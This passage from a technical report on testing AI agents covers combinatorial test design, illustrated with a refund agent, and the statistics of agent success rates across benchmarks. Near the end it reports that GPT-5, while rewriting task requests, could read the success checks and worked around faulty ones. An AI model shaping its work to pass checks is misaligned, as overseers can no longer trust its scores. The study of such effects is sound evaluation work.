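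τ²-bench's generator avoids most of the search that an abstract scenario requires, because every fault comes with its own fix. In return, it can only produce problems made from faults that somebody has already written. Keren and colleagues' method is closer to the abstract level, since it proposes a sequence first and then has to find out whether a solvable task can be built around it.

A variable number of parts doesn't always require the abstract level. A tester could describe the τ²-bench phone with 15 parameters, one for each group, whose values are the faults in the group plus "none". The generator's rules would become constraints between the parameters. This fits Neurohr and colleagues' conclusion that logical scenarios are probably expressive enough in practice. A tester could also describe sequences of up to 15 commands with one parameter for each position, but drawing the values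 independently would produce mostly nonsense, as the 6.7% figure shows.

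## Building a parameter space for one software task

A tester describing a task family by parameters has to choose which parameters to include and which of their values to test. A refund task is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent receives the request "Refund this customer's order", with a name and a postcode. The shop refunds returned items up to the 30th day after delivery. The request always has the same wording, and only the stored data vary.

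The example has four factors (parameters that the tester changes deliberately), each with three values:

| Factor | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order age | Day 10, well inside the deadline | Day 30, the last day | Day 31, past the deadline |
| Payment | Card | Gift card | Split between the two |
| Items | One, returned | Several, all returned | Several, partly returned |
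| Customers with that name | One | Two | Many |

### Choosing the values

An order can be any number of days old, so the tester has to pick a few ages to test. One method is to divide the range into equivalence classes and test one value from each. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a system that admits most employees only between 9 am and 5 pm. The system should treat 4:00 am and 7:03 am alike, so one time before 9 am can represent the rest.

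Mistakes are more likely at the edge of a class, so testers add boundary values. In another of the guide's examples, a cash machine should allow withdrawals of up to $300, but the programmer wrote "less than 300". A test with $300 reveals the mistake, unlike a test with $305. An agent could misread "up to the 30th day" in the same way, and only an order on day 30 would reveal it. Strict boundary testing would use days 29, 30 and 31, but the order example replaces day 29 with day 10, which belongs to the same class.

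Ostrand and Balcer (1988), in *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*, turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure. The tester reads the specification and lists the inputs and environmental conditions that could affect the result. They then identify the important properties of each, called categories, and divide each category into choices. For a command that searches a file for a pattern, one category is the number of matches, and its choices are none, exactly one, and more than one.

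The number of customers with the same name works similarly. With one, the agent can't pick the wrong person, but with two it has to compare postcodes. How many count as "many" depends on the software. Ostrand and Balcer suggest that if a sorting program reserves memory in blocks of 256, the tester should try lists just below, at and above that size. If the shop's system shows ten customers per page, "many" should be more than ten, so that the right customer can be on the second page. The agent that never scrolled to AndroidWorld's hidden expense categories had a similar problem.

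*Automated Tool Support for Category-Partition Testing* (Labiche, 2026) states that the choices in a category should not overlap and should together cover every possible value. The refund factors fail the second requirement because they leave out a name that matches no customer, a payment by bank transfer and an order with no returned items. The tester can explicitly exclude these cases or mark them as "single" choices, which need only one test each.

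Writing the choices down also exposes gaps in the rules. The shop's deadline doesn't specify a time zone, for example, so a customer abroad might still be on day 30 when the shop is on day 31. Ostrand and Balcer regard asking the specification's writers about such gaps as a form of testing in itself.

### Nine configurations for 54 pairs

If everything else stays fixed, the four factors give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 configurations. There are six ways to choose two of the four factors, and each choice has nine combinations of values, so there are 54 pairs. One configuration contains six of them, which means that at least nine configurations are necessary to cover them all. A standard array does it in exactly nine:

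| Row | Order age | Payment | Items | Customers with that name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 10 | Card | One | One |
| 2 | Day 10 | Gift card | Several, all returned | Two |
| 3 | Day 10 | Split | Several, partly returned | Many |
| 4 | Day 30 | Card | Several, all returned | Many |
| 5 | Day 30 | Gift card | Several, partly returned | One |
| 6 | Day 30 | Split | One | Two |
| 7 | Day 31 | Card | Several, partly returned | Two |
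| 8 | Day 31 | Gift card | One | Many |
| 9 | Day 31 | Split | Several, all returned | One |

Gift cards, for instance, appear in rows 2, 5 and 8, once with each order age, each kind of return and each number of customers. An array in which every pair appears equally often is called an orthogonal array. A covering array only has to include every pair at least once, so covering arrays exist for many more combinations of factors and values. Nine configurations drawn at random would cover about 35 of the 54 pairs on average.

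The array covers only a third of the possible combinations of three values. There are four ways to choose three factors and 27 combinations for each, which makes 108 triples. Each of the nine rows contains four triples, and none repeats because no two rows share more than one value, so the array covers 36. It never tests a split payment with a partial return on the last day, for example.

Covering all the triples takes at least 27 rows, because the first three factors alone have 27 combinations and each row contains only one of them. Exactly 27 rows are enough if the tester numbers the values of each factor 0, 1 and 2 and uses the configurations whose four numbers add up to a multiple of three.

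The reduction in configurations grows quickly with the number of factors. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give the example of nine Android phone settings with 172,800 combinations, where 29 configurations cover every pair of values and 137 cover every triple. The number of configurations needed rises roughly with vᵗ log n, where n is the number of factors, v is the number of values for each factor and t is the size of the combinations to cover. Adding values therefore increases the number of configurations much more than adding factors does, and they recommend at most eight to ten values per factor.

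Coverage can also refer to what the agent does. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes five measures, and the simplest is the share of the agent's tools that the tests make it use. If the refund agent has one tool for looking up orders and another for issuing refunds, row 1 alone should give full tool coverage, although it contains only six of the 54 pairs. *AgentAssay* acknowledges that this measure ignores variety in each tool's inputs and has a separate measure for that.

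### An impossible combination

Suppose the shop charges each item to a single payment method, so a customer can split a payment only when buying several items. This constraint rules out nine configurations (three order ages times three numbers of customers) and leaves 72. It also makes row 6 impossible.

An automatic feasibility check like DigiWorld's would reject row 6, but deleting the row would leave five other pairs without cover:

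- day 30 with a split payment
- day 30 with one item
- day 30 with two customers
- a split payment with two customers
- one item with two customers

No single row can restore all five, because it would need both a split payment and a single item. Two rows can:

| Row | Order age | Payment | Items | Customers with that name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6a | Day 30 | Split | Several, all returned | Two |
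| 6b | Day 30 | Card | One | Two |

The array now needs ten rows. In nine rows, each payment type could appear only three times, once with each order age. Card and gift card would each need one row for a single item, one for a full return and one for a partial return. Single items would then appear in only two rows, too few to pair them with all three order ages.

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei likewise warn against simply deleting impossible rows. Their software takes the constraints as input and builds an array that satisfies them. A constraint doesn't always lengthen the array. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) give an example in which one combination of three values is impossible. The constraint removes two of 36 configurations, but every pair of values can still occur, and nine rows cover all the pairs.

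### The success check needs the parameters too

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei point out that a thousand test inputs are of little help if the tester can't determine what the software should do with each. In the refund task, three of the four factors change the correct result. The order's age determines whether the agent should refund anything, the returned items determine the amount, and the payment determines where the money goes. The number of customers with the same name is the only outcome-preserving factor, because the postcode always identifies the right customer.

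Suppose a one-item order is a €40 lamp and larger orders also include a €25 book. A partial return means the customer sent back only the book. In a split payment, the customer paid for the lamp with the card and the book with the gift card. The required refund is then €40 to the card in row 1, €65 to the gift card in row 2, and €25 to the gift card in row 3. Row 7 requires no refund.

As in AndroidWorld, the success check has to compute the right result from these values. It applies the shop's rules:

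1. If the order is past day 30, expect no refund.
2. Otherwise, expect the price of each returned item back on the card or gift card that paid for it.
3. In either case, expect no other changes, including to customers with the same name.

An agent that handles refunds perfectly but ignores the deadline scores 70% on the ten rows. An agent that never refunds anything passes rows 7, 8 and 9, so it scores 30%. Checking the agent's reply as well helps, as with τ-bench's non-refundable ticket.

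The late orders in rows 7 to 9 cause a less obvious problem. The agent should stop once it has seen the date, so the payment and the items make no difference. Seven pairs appear only in those rows, including a gift card with a single item. The array includes these pairs, but no row requires the agent to refund a single item to a gift card. To fix this, the tester can copy the three rows and change the order's age to day 10 in the copies, for a total of 13 configurations.

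### How many factors it takes to trigger a software fault

Covering pairs makes sense if most failures depend on one or two factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and counted how many conditions each failure required. The NIST guide combines their results with those of similar studies. The table gives the share of failures that required no more than the stated number of factors:

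| Factors | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA data system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |

No failure required more than six factors. Testing every pair would have triggered nearly all the failures in medical devices, but only 62% of those in network security. These figures cover only reports that were detailed enough to analyse, which for medical devices meant 109 of 342 recalls. Failures that require an unusual combination may also be less likely to be reported.

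One possible explanation is that programs seldom base a decision on many variables. In the avionics software the guide cites, 74% of 7,685 branching conditions involved one variable and 94% involved at most two. Only those variables need to have the wrong values to trigger a fault inside such a branch.

More recent work supports using coverage for ordinary software. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 sets of tests on eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a set covers is a valid predictor of how many faults it detects. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* mentions several studies in which covering combinations of four to six factors revealed every fault that exhaustive testing had found, but adds that such coverage does not guarantee this result.

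### Why agents may be different

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limited their argument to software whose variables have few distinct values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Agents often violate both conditions, because they read free text and one wrong tap can change every screen that follows.

Agents also fail at random. An ordinary program with a faulty branch usually fails every time the branch runs, so one test is enough to reveal the fault. But if an agent fails 20% of the time when a gift card coincides with a partial return, it takes 14 runs of that combination to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If the agent also fails 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, there is a 65% chance of at least one unrelated failure in ten runs, so one failed row is weak evidence about the cause.

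In a space this small, the array loses much of its advantage because each configuration has to be run repeatedly. Running the ten rows 14 times each takes 140 runs. Running all 72 possible configurations twice takes 144 and also covers every triple, and each pair is still run between 12 and 18 times.

The explanation based on branches may not apply to agents either, because a language model computes its output from all the text and images it has received, rather than testing one or two named variables to choose a path. Its failures may still depend on few factors. In the OpenApps tests, for example, UI-TARS failed mainly when a dark theme coincided with a high screen resolution. But establishing this requires data on agents, not just studies of ordinary software. Those studies apply more directly to the conventional code that connects a model to its tools.

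### Four-way coverage compared with search

To use these methods on free text, a tester first has to turn the text into factors. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) does this for two assistants that recommend places to drivers, one of them an industrial system from BMW. It describes each request by 13 features. Some concern content, such as the type of place, the cuisine and the minimum rating. Others concern style, such as politeness and slang, or disturbances, such as missing words and fillers like "hm".

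The features have about 11.7 million combinations. Constraints remove senseless ones, such as a request for a hospital with a particular cuisine. A language model then writes a request for each combination the tester wants to try, and the assistant answers it.

Sorokin and colleagues compared three ways of choosing combinations within the same time limit. One drew them at random, and another aimed to cover combinations of four features. The third was an evolutionary search, which keeps the requests with the worst answers, exchanges features between them, changes a few features at random and repeats. They also used these methods to look for malicious requests that produce unsafe answers from six language models.

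The search had the highest failure rate in every comparison. Its rate was on average 2.5 times that of the other methods in the driving tests and 2.2 times that of the best alternative in the safety tests, where four-way coverage generally did about as well as random sampling.

The similar results for coverage and random sampling don't prove that low-order combinations are unimportant for language models. Each run had about 1,000 tests, and random sampling covers so many combinations at that size that the coverage method had little to add. If every feature had five values, 1,000 random requests would include nearly every triple and about 80% of the four-way combinations. With only ten or twenty tests per task, which may be all an agent developer can afford, the difference in coverage would be much larger.

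The search's lead also needs some qualification. A language model judged the answers, and its verdicts matched human ones only moderately well (an F1 score of 0.71 in the driving tests, where 1 is perfect). A search for bad scores will therefore also find answers the judge wrongly marked down. Sorokin and colleagues also grouped the failures by similarity. On four of the six models in the safety tests, coverage and random sampling reached more of these groups than the search did, but on GPT-5-Chat, where failures were hardest to find, the search reached slightly more.

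### Choosing from tasks that already exist

Developers often have too many tasks to run them all after every change. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn et al., 2026) tests 14 ways of choosing a subset on ten agent benchmarks, using published results for 12 to 101 agents on each. Its version of category partition groups the tasks by properties such as subject, length and whether the text contains an error message, then takes one task from each category in turn. Another method has a language model rate each task's difficulty before any agent attempts it.

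The table shows the median results for 13 agents on SWE-bench Verified, when each method chose 100 of the 500 tasks:

| | Random | Category partition | Rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the estimated success rate | 3.3 points | 1.8 points | 25.8 points |
| Failures found | 27.4 | 29 | 53 |
| Cost of the runs | $45 | $47 | $80 |

Running all 500 tasks cost about $225. Choosing the tasks that look hardest nearly doubles the number of failures found but makes the success rate look far too low. A search for dangerous cut-ins has the same trade-off.

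The evidence that category partition estimates the success rate better than random choice is weaker than the SWE-bench figures suggest. Its median error was smaller on seven of the ten benchmarks but larger on the other three. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, its median error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice. If the two methods were equally good, category partition would still do better on at least seven of ten benchmarks about 17% of the time. Asgari and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage, but their test treats each of 298 combinations of benchmark and agent as separate evidence. All the agents on a benchmark share the same selection of tasks, so the test counts one lucky selection many times.

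Sorting an existing list into categories can also show what is missing from it. The 500 tasks fell into 89 categories. Thirty of these contained a single task, while the five largest held 35% of the tasks. A developer who defines the parameters first, as in the refund example, can see such gaps before writing the tasks.

### How far the analogy with driving holds

The search for dangerous cut-ins relied on outcomes changing smoothly with ordered values, such as the gap in metres. Payment types have no natural order, and an agent that handles both cards and gift cards may still mishandle a split payment. Even when values are ordered, the correct result can change abruptly. For example, a purchase on day 30 requires a full refund, while one on day 31 requires none. There is also no near miss like a car stopping just short of a collision, so a search program can't use a plain success check to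 measure whether it is getting closer to a failure.

Some software factors are usefully ordered, though, such as the number of records in a list or steps in a task. If an agent reliably finds the right customer among two and among 100, it will probably find the right one among 50. The length of a task's description can behave similarly. Asgari and colleagues report that, in one group of SWE-bench tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 9 of the 59 with the shortest descriptions and 7 of the 14 with the longest.

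A tester can also measure distance by counting how many factors differ between two configurations. The search in *STELLAR* relies on a similar idea when it changes a few features of a request that produced a bad answer. The search outperformed random sampling, which suggests that requests sharing features with a failed one are more likely to fail too, although one or two especially difficult features could produce the same result. To guide the search, Sorokin and colleagues replaced the pass/fail verdict with a graded score.

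Driving also has discrete factors, such as the number of lanes or whether the road is straight or curved, and its continuous factors do not guarantee smooth results, as Neurohr and colleagues warned. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) describes how sudden glare can make a camera miss the vehicle ahead, although object-tracking software will often correct a single missed frame. Driving and the refund task therefore differ in degree. The dominant factors in a cut-in, speed and distance, are continuous, while only the order's age and the number of customers have a natural ordering in the refund task.

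Exposure, or how often each situation occurs in practice, is harder to transfer. Drone recordings show how often drivers leave a short gap, but shops rarely publish how many refund requests arrive late or involve a split payment. The array can't supply these frequencies because it includes each value about equally often to reduce the number of runs. If 2% of real requests were late, the agent that ignores the deadline would handle 98% of requests correctly, although it scores 70% on the ten rows.

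A shop could get the frequencies from its own records, which contain the date, payment and items of every order. The tester could then use them to weight the results from the array, or sample configurations in the same proportions. However, the frequencies may change once an agent handles the requests. Customers may stop asking for late refunds if the staff always refuse them, and start again if they discover that the agent agrees.

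Free text is the hardest part to fit into a parameter space. The refund example avoids this problem by keeping the request fixed, but real customers would phrase it in many different ways. *STELLAR* reduces wording to a few features with three to five values each, such as formal, neutral and slangy. Labiche's two requirements are hard to check for such values because people may disagree about whether a sentence is neutral or slangy. Slangy requests can also affect a model quite differently from one another, so one may not represent the rest. Two experts reviewed 50 of the generated driving requests and judged 93.5% valid on average.

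Developers seem to find open-ended values hard to test in ordinary code too. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the code around the language model in ten popular open-source agents. The developers' own tests ran on average only 44% of the lines that depend on the model's output. Coverage was generally better where the code handled a limited set of values, such as permitted tool actions, than where the values were open-ended.

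Driving engineers have a similar problem with camera images, since no list contains every possible appearance of a road. They usually restrict the conditions in which the system may operate, for example to motorways without pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues say they know of no method that defines such conditions completely. A shop can restrict its agent in a similar way by replacing the free-text request with a form with fields for the order number and the returned items. The tester then has a list of values again, but the result applies only to customers who use the form.

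## How much of a change in success rate is chance

An agent's success rate can differ between two tests because the tasks differ, or because the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails the same task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that single-run benchmark scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation stayed above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most likely next word. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small differences grew into different strategies.

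### Splitting the variance

Suppose a tester picks a configuration at random, runs the agent once, and counts a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Let p be the agent's true success rate on a configuration and p̄ the average of p over all of them. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the result is p̄(1 − p̄), and it always splits as follows:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

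The average of p(1 − p) measures the agent's own randomness. It is zero if each configuration either always passes or always fails. The variance of p measures sensitivity, which is how much the success rate differs between configurations.

If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each configuration, its pass/fail results have a variance of 0.25, all due to randomness. An agent that always passes half the configurations and always fails the rest has the same variance, but all of it is due to sensitivity to the configuration. Distinguishing the two agents takes at least two runs per configuration. Suppose that 20% of configurations produce one pass and one failure in two runs. If p is the agent's chance of passing a given configuration, the average of p(1 − p) is half that share, or 0.10, which is the variance due to randomness. With an overall success rate of 50%, the variance of p, which measures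 sensitivity, is then 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15.

With more runs, a tester can calculate the variance of the observed success rates and subtract the part due to randomness, which is the average variance within a configuration divided by the number of runs. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) uses this method to compare versions of agents produced by automatic improvement methods. The result can be negative, which means that the versions differed no more than they would by chance. This happened for 9 of 117 sets of versions, and the paper reports zero for those.

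*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions in which a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks four times. The agent failed 83 tasks in all eight attempts, passed 10 in all eight, and had mixed results on only 35. The variance from randomness within tasks was therefore only 34% of what the usual formula gives for 512 independent runs with the same chance of success. This made the standard error of each session's score about 1.0 percentage point instead of 1.75. The sessions had 103 and 97 passes, a difference of 1.2 points. Chance easily explains this difference, since its standard error is about 1.4 points.

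### Many configurations or many repeats

If a tester draws C configurations at random and runs each R times, the variance of the average success rate is

(variance of p) / C + (average of p(1 − p)) / (C × R).

For a fixed total of C × R runs, only the variance of p depends on how the tester divides them, and it shrinks as C grows. One run on each of many configurations therefore gives the best estimate of the average. In the following example, the average success rate is 50%, the variance of p is 0.09 and the tester can afford 100 runs:

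| Configurations | Runs on each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 2 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 10 | 10.3 points |
| 5 | 20 | 14.0 points |

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends testing many configurations rather than repeating a few many times, but doesn't prove that this is better. This formula does. The formula assumes that the tester wants to know about configurations beyond the ones tested. For a fixed list of tasks, as in the coding example, differences in difficulty between tasks add no error because every test includes the same tasks.

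Attributing a change in success rate to a particular factor requires a different design. If an agent passes 14 of 20 runs in the light theme and 11 of 20 in the dark theme, the difference is 15 percentage points, but its standard error is also about 15 points. If the true rates were 70% and 55%, the tester would need about 160 runs per theme for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

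The tester could spread those runs across 160 matched pairs of configurations that differ only in theme, running each configuration once instead of repeating a single one. This measures the average effect of the theme, and the difficulty of each task largely cancels out. But if the dark theme helped on half of the tasks and hurt equally on the others, the average effect would be zero. To find that pattern, the tester has to repeat the runs within each pair.

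In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied five settings of an agent, such as its time limit and how much information it received. They tested all 432 combinations, with five runs each on four scientific tasks. Each of the four levels of information appeared in the same 108 combinations of the other settings, so the researchers could compare the levels directly. Results for individual combinations were much less certain. Repeating a run changed whether the agent finished at all in 42% of cases, and the researchers estimate that a reliable comparison takes about five runs.

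Small differences require many more runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues for the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the runs needed because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

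### Confidence intervals for a few runs

The simplest 95% interval for a success rate, called the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. It fails when every run passes or every run fails. For three passes out of three, it runs from 100% to 100%, even though three runs are too few to show that the agent always succeeds.

The Wilson interval instead contains every true rate p for which p̂ would be within 1.96 standard errors, calculating the standard error from p rather than p̂. With z = 1.96, this gives

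[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For three passes out of three, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 44% to 100%, while the Wald interval has zero width. D'Oro and colleagues compared the two intervals in a simulation based on DigiWorld results. With three runs per configuration, the Wald interval contained the true rate 25% of the time and the Wilson interval about 95% of the time. The Wald interval did so poorly because most of the simulated results were three passes or three failures, and its width is zero in both cases.

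Both formulas assume independent runs. They work for repeats of one configuration, or for single runs on configurations drawn independently, but not for a pool of results in which some runs share a configuration or template.

### AndroidWorld's three seeds

The three AndroidWorld scores of 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% have a standard deviation of 3.7 points. If the 116 results for a seed were independent and each had a 29% chance of success, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.29 × 0.71 / 116), or 4.2 points. The standard deviation due to chance should be lower than this because some templates are much easier than others. If the reduction were as large as in the coding example, chance would produce about 2.5 points, and three scores would still have a standard deviation of 3.7 points or more about 11% of the time.

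Running more seeds wouldn't show whether the values in a template's blanks affect success. Each seed gives one run of each template on one randomly drawn instance, and the variance of that pass-or-fail result depends only on the template's average success rate, no matter how much the values matter. A tester would have to repeat a single seed and compare the spread between those repeats with the spread between seeds. The spread between repeats would be smaller if the values mattered.

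The 20-run comparison did this for single templates. An agent with a 30% chance of success would fail 20 times in a row less than 0.1% of the time, so the repeated failures on a specific expense and a specific note edit were not bad luck. If an agent passes 0 of 20 runs with the fixed seed, 5 passes in 20 runs with varied seeds are enough for a significant difference. Rawles and colleagues found no significant difference for the other three templates, but this doesn't show that the parameter values had no effect on success, because the fixed seed may have drawn an instance of average difficulty.

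### The best and worst versions in OpenApps

Ullrich and colleagues mention three random seeds per task, but their published rates imply more runs than that. GPT-4o forwarded a message in 14.29% (one in seven) of runs in one version and 7.14% (one in 14) in another. Other rates fit eight, nine or 17 runs. A reasonable estimate is seven runs for most versions and more for the default one.

If an agent had a true success rate of 50% in all eight versions and ran seven times in each, its best and worst results would differ by about 52 points on average. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rates on the same task ranged from 20% to 100%, a gap of 80 points. With seven runs per version, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 4% of the time. However, some versions may have had only four or five runs, which would make a wide gap more likely. Ullrich and colleagues also singled out this task because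 it varied the most of the 15. The result is therefore weak evidence that the differences between versions affected Claude's success rate.

Averages over all 15 tasks are more precise. GPT-4o's average ranged from 78% to 84% across the eight versions. Its results on the individual tasks suggest a standard error of roughly 2 points per version. With an error of that size, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by 6 or 7 points even if all eight versions were equally difficult, so there is no sign that any of the changes affected GPT-4o.

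Kimi-VL's success rate over all tasks fell by 27 points, from 29% to 2%, which is too large a drop to be chance. If eight versions were equally difficult, the largest difference between any two would average about 10 points with seven runs per task and only about 15 with three. UI-TARS, which scored between 5% and 43%, also varied far more than chance would explain.

### The average shift in DigiWorld

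DigiWorld's average shift ignores the direction of each difference, so it is above zero even when the change has no effect. The size of this floor depends on the number of runs and on the success rate:

| Runs on each side | Average shift if both true rates are 50% | If both are 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

If both rates are 0% or 100%, the shift expected from chance alone is zero. Claude Opus 4.6's average shifts ranged from 0.144 to 0.186 across the four kinds of change, and how much of that could be chance depends heavily on the number of runs behind each pair.

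D'Oro and colleagues give conflicting figures for the number of runs per configuration, with 20 in the main text and three in an appendix. Three is more plausible, because at 20 the reported total of 7,740 runs would cover only one configuration per template, leaving no second configuration to pair it with.

About 68% of configurations had a success rate of 0% and about 32% had one of 100%, so if each had three runs, almost none passed just once or twice. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each run would get such a mixed result three-quarters of the time. Either the models behaved almost identically whenever they repeated a configuration, in which case most of the measured shifts are real, or each configuration had only one run. A single run always gives 0% or 100%, so it can't separate sensitivity from randomness.

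The appendix concludes the opposite, that randomness explains nearly all the differences between configurations of a template. It reports an observed standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.28 expected from randomness alone, and concludes that the true value is about 0.05. But subtracting the expected variance from the observed variance gives a negative number, which would count as zero under the rule in *The Resolution Hypothesis*. The 0.28 is also probably too high, because the calculation seems to use the same average chance of success for every configuration and so counts differences in difficulty as randomness.

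If 0.05 were right, the true success rates of two configurations of the same template would differ by about 0.06 on average, roughly a third of the measured shift for themes. If the models were as consistent as the success rates suggest, nearly all of the measured shift would be real. The published figures aren't enough to tell which is the case. A tester could measure the shift due to chance directly by running the same configurations in two separate batches and calculating the average shift between the batches.

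### Resampling at several levels

A tester who wants an interval for a whole benchmark can use the bootstrap. A program draws results at random from the real data until it has a dataset of the same size, in which some results may appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the score for that dataset, repeats the whole process perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

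DigiWorld groups runs by configuration, configurations by template and templates by app. The hierarchical bootstrap in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* resamples templates within each app, then the instance values, data profiles, themes and starting states for each template, and finally the runs. It keeps the 15 apps fixed and gives them equal weight, because the researchers chose them deliberately. The resulting interval therefore doesn't cover how an agent would perform in other apps.

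D'Oro and colleagues tested this on 200 simulated experiments, each with 15 apps, eight templates per app, 27 configurations per template and three runs per configuration. They counted how often a supposed 95% interval contained the true score:

| Levels resampled | Intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and templates | 95% |

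Templates matter most because their success rates differed widely, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within an app. With only eight templates per app, this adds about 2.3 points to the standard error of the overall score. The runs add about 0.4 points, and configurations add less than 0.1 points because they differed so little in the simulation. The rise from 17% to 56% must therefore come mostly from counting the randomness in the runs twice, since redrawing a configuration also redraws the luck in its three runs.

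The full method can also produce intervals that are too wide. In another simulation, where templates differed less, its intervals contained the true score every time. Resampling runs alone gave intervals one-fifth as wide, which contained the true score 60% of the time.

Whether to resample tasks depends on whether the result should apply only to the tasks tested or to other tasks as well. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on 26 engineering tasks and calculated intervals with and without resampling the tasks. With the tasks held fixed, the 95% interval for the score ran from 0.305 to 0.326. That is a precise estimate of how the agent would do on the same 26 tasks again, but it leaves out the uncertainty about other engineering tasks.

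### Comparing two conditions task by task

D'Oro and colleagues conclude that the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro on DigiWorld wasn't meaningful because their intervals overlapped widely. But overlap is a weak test, because both intervals include uncertainty about how hard the templates are, and both models were tested on the same templates. A paired test removes this shared uncertainty by comparing the two models' results on each task.

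Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used two such tests on 361 OSWorld tasks, with three runs per task in each condition. McNemar's test, as they apply it, calls a task reliable if all three runs pass. If b tasks became reliable after a change and c stopped being reliable, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. By chance alone, about as many tasks would become reliable as would stop being reliable. A net loss of 20 reliable tasks is therefore significant if 10 became reliable and 30 stopped (400/40 = 10), but not if 100 became reliable and 120 stopped (400/220 = 1.8).

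McNemar's test ignores a task that goes from no passes to two, but the Wilcoxon signed-rank test counts such partial changes. It ranks tasks by how much their number of passes changed, then checks whether the rises outweigh the falls.

The researchers applied both tests to changes in the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost a net 20 reliable tasks, which was significant on both tests. GPT-5 lost a net 10 and Kimi K2.5 a net one, neither significant. These figures understate the effect because the "changed" condition reused one of the three original runs. Claude's success rate fell by 2.7 points across all three runs, so it must have fallen by about 4 points in the two new runs.

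Clearer instructions made a bigger difference. GPT-5 rewrote the requests to include details that the success check required but the original requests left out. The share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent passed all three times rose from 45% to 58%, and Claude's rose from 61% to 67%. Kimi passed only nine more tasks all three times, which wasn't significant on McNemar's test, but its passes per task rose significantly on the Wilcoxon test.

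Some of an agent's apparent randomness may therefore come from ambiguity in the request. "Make Times New Roman the default font" could refer to the open document or to all future ones, and an agent that chooses differently from run to run will pass only some of the time. But GPT-5 could read the success checks when it rewrote the requests, so some of the improvement from rewriting them came from working around faulty checks. For example, one task asked for five addresses but its check accepted only three, and the rewritten request asked for three.
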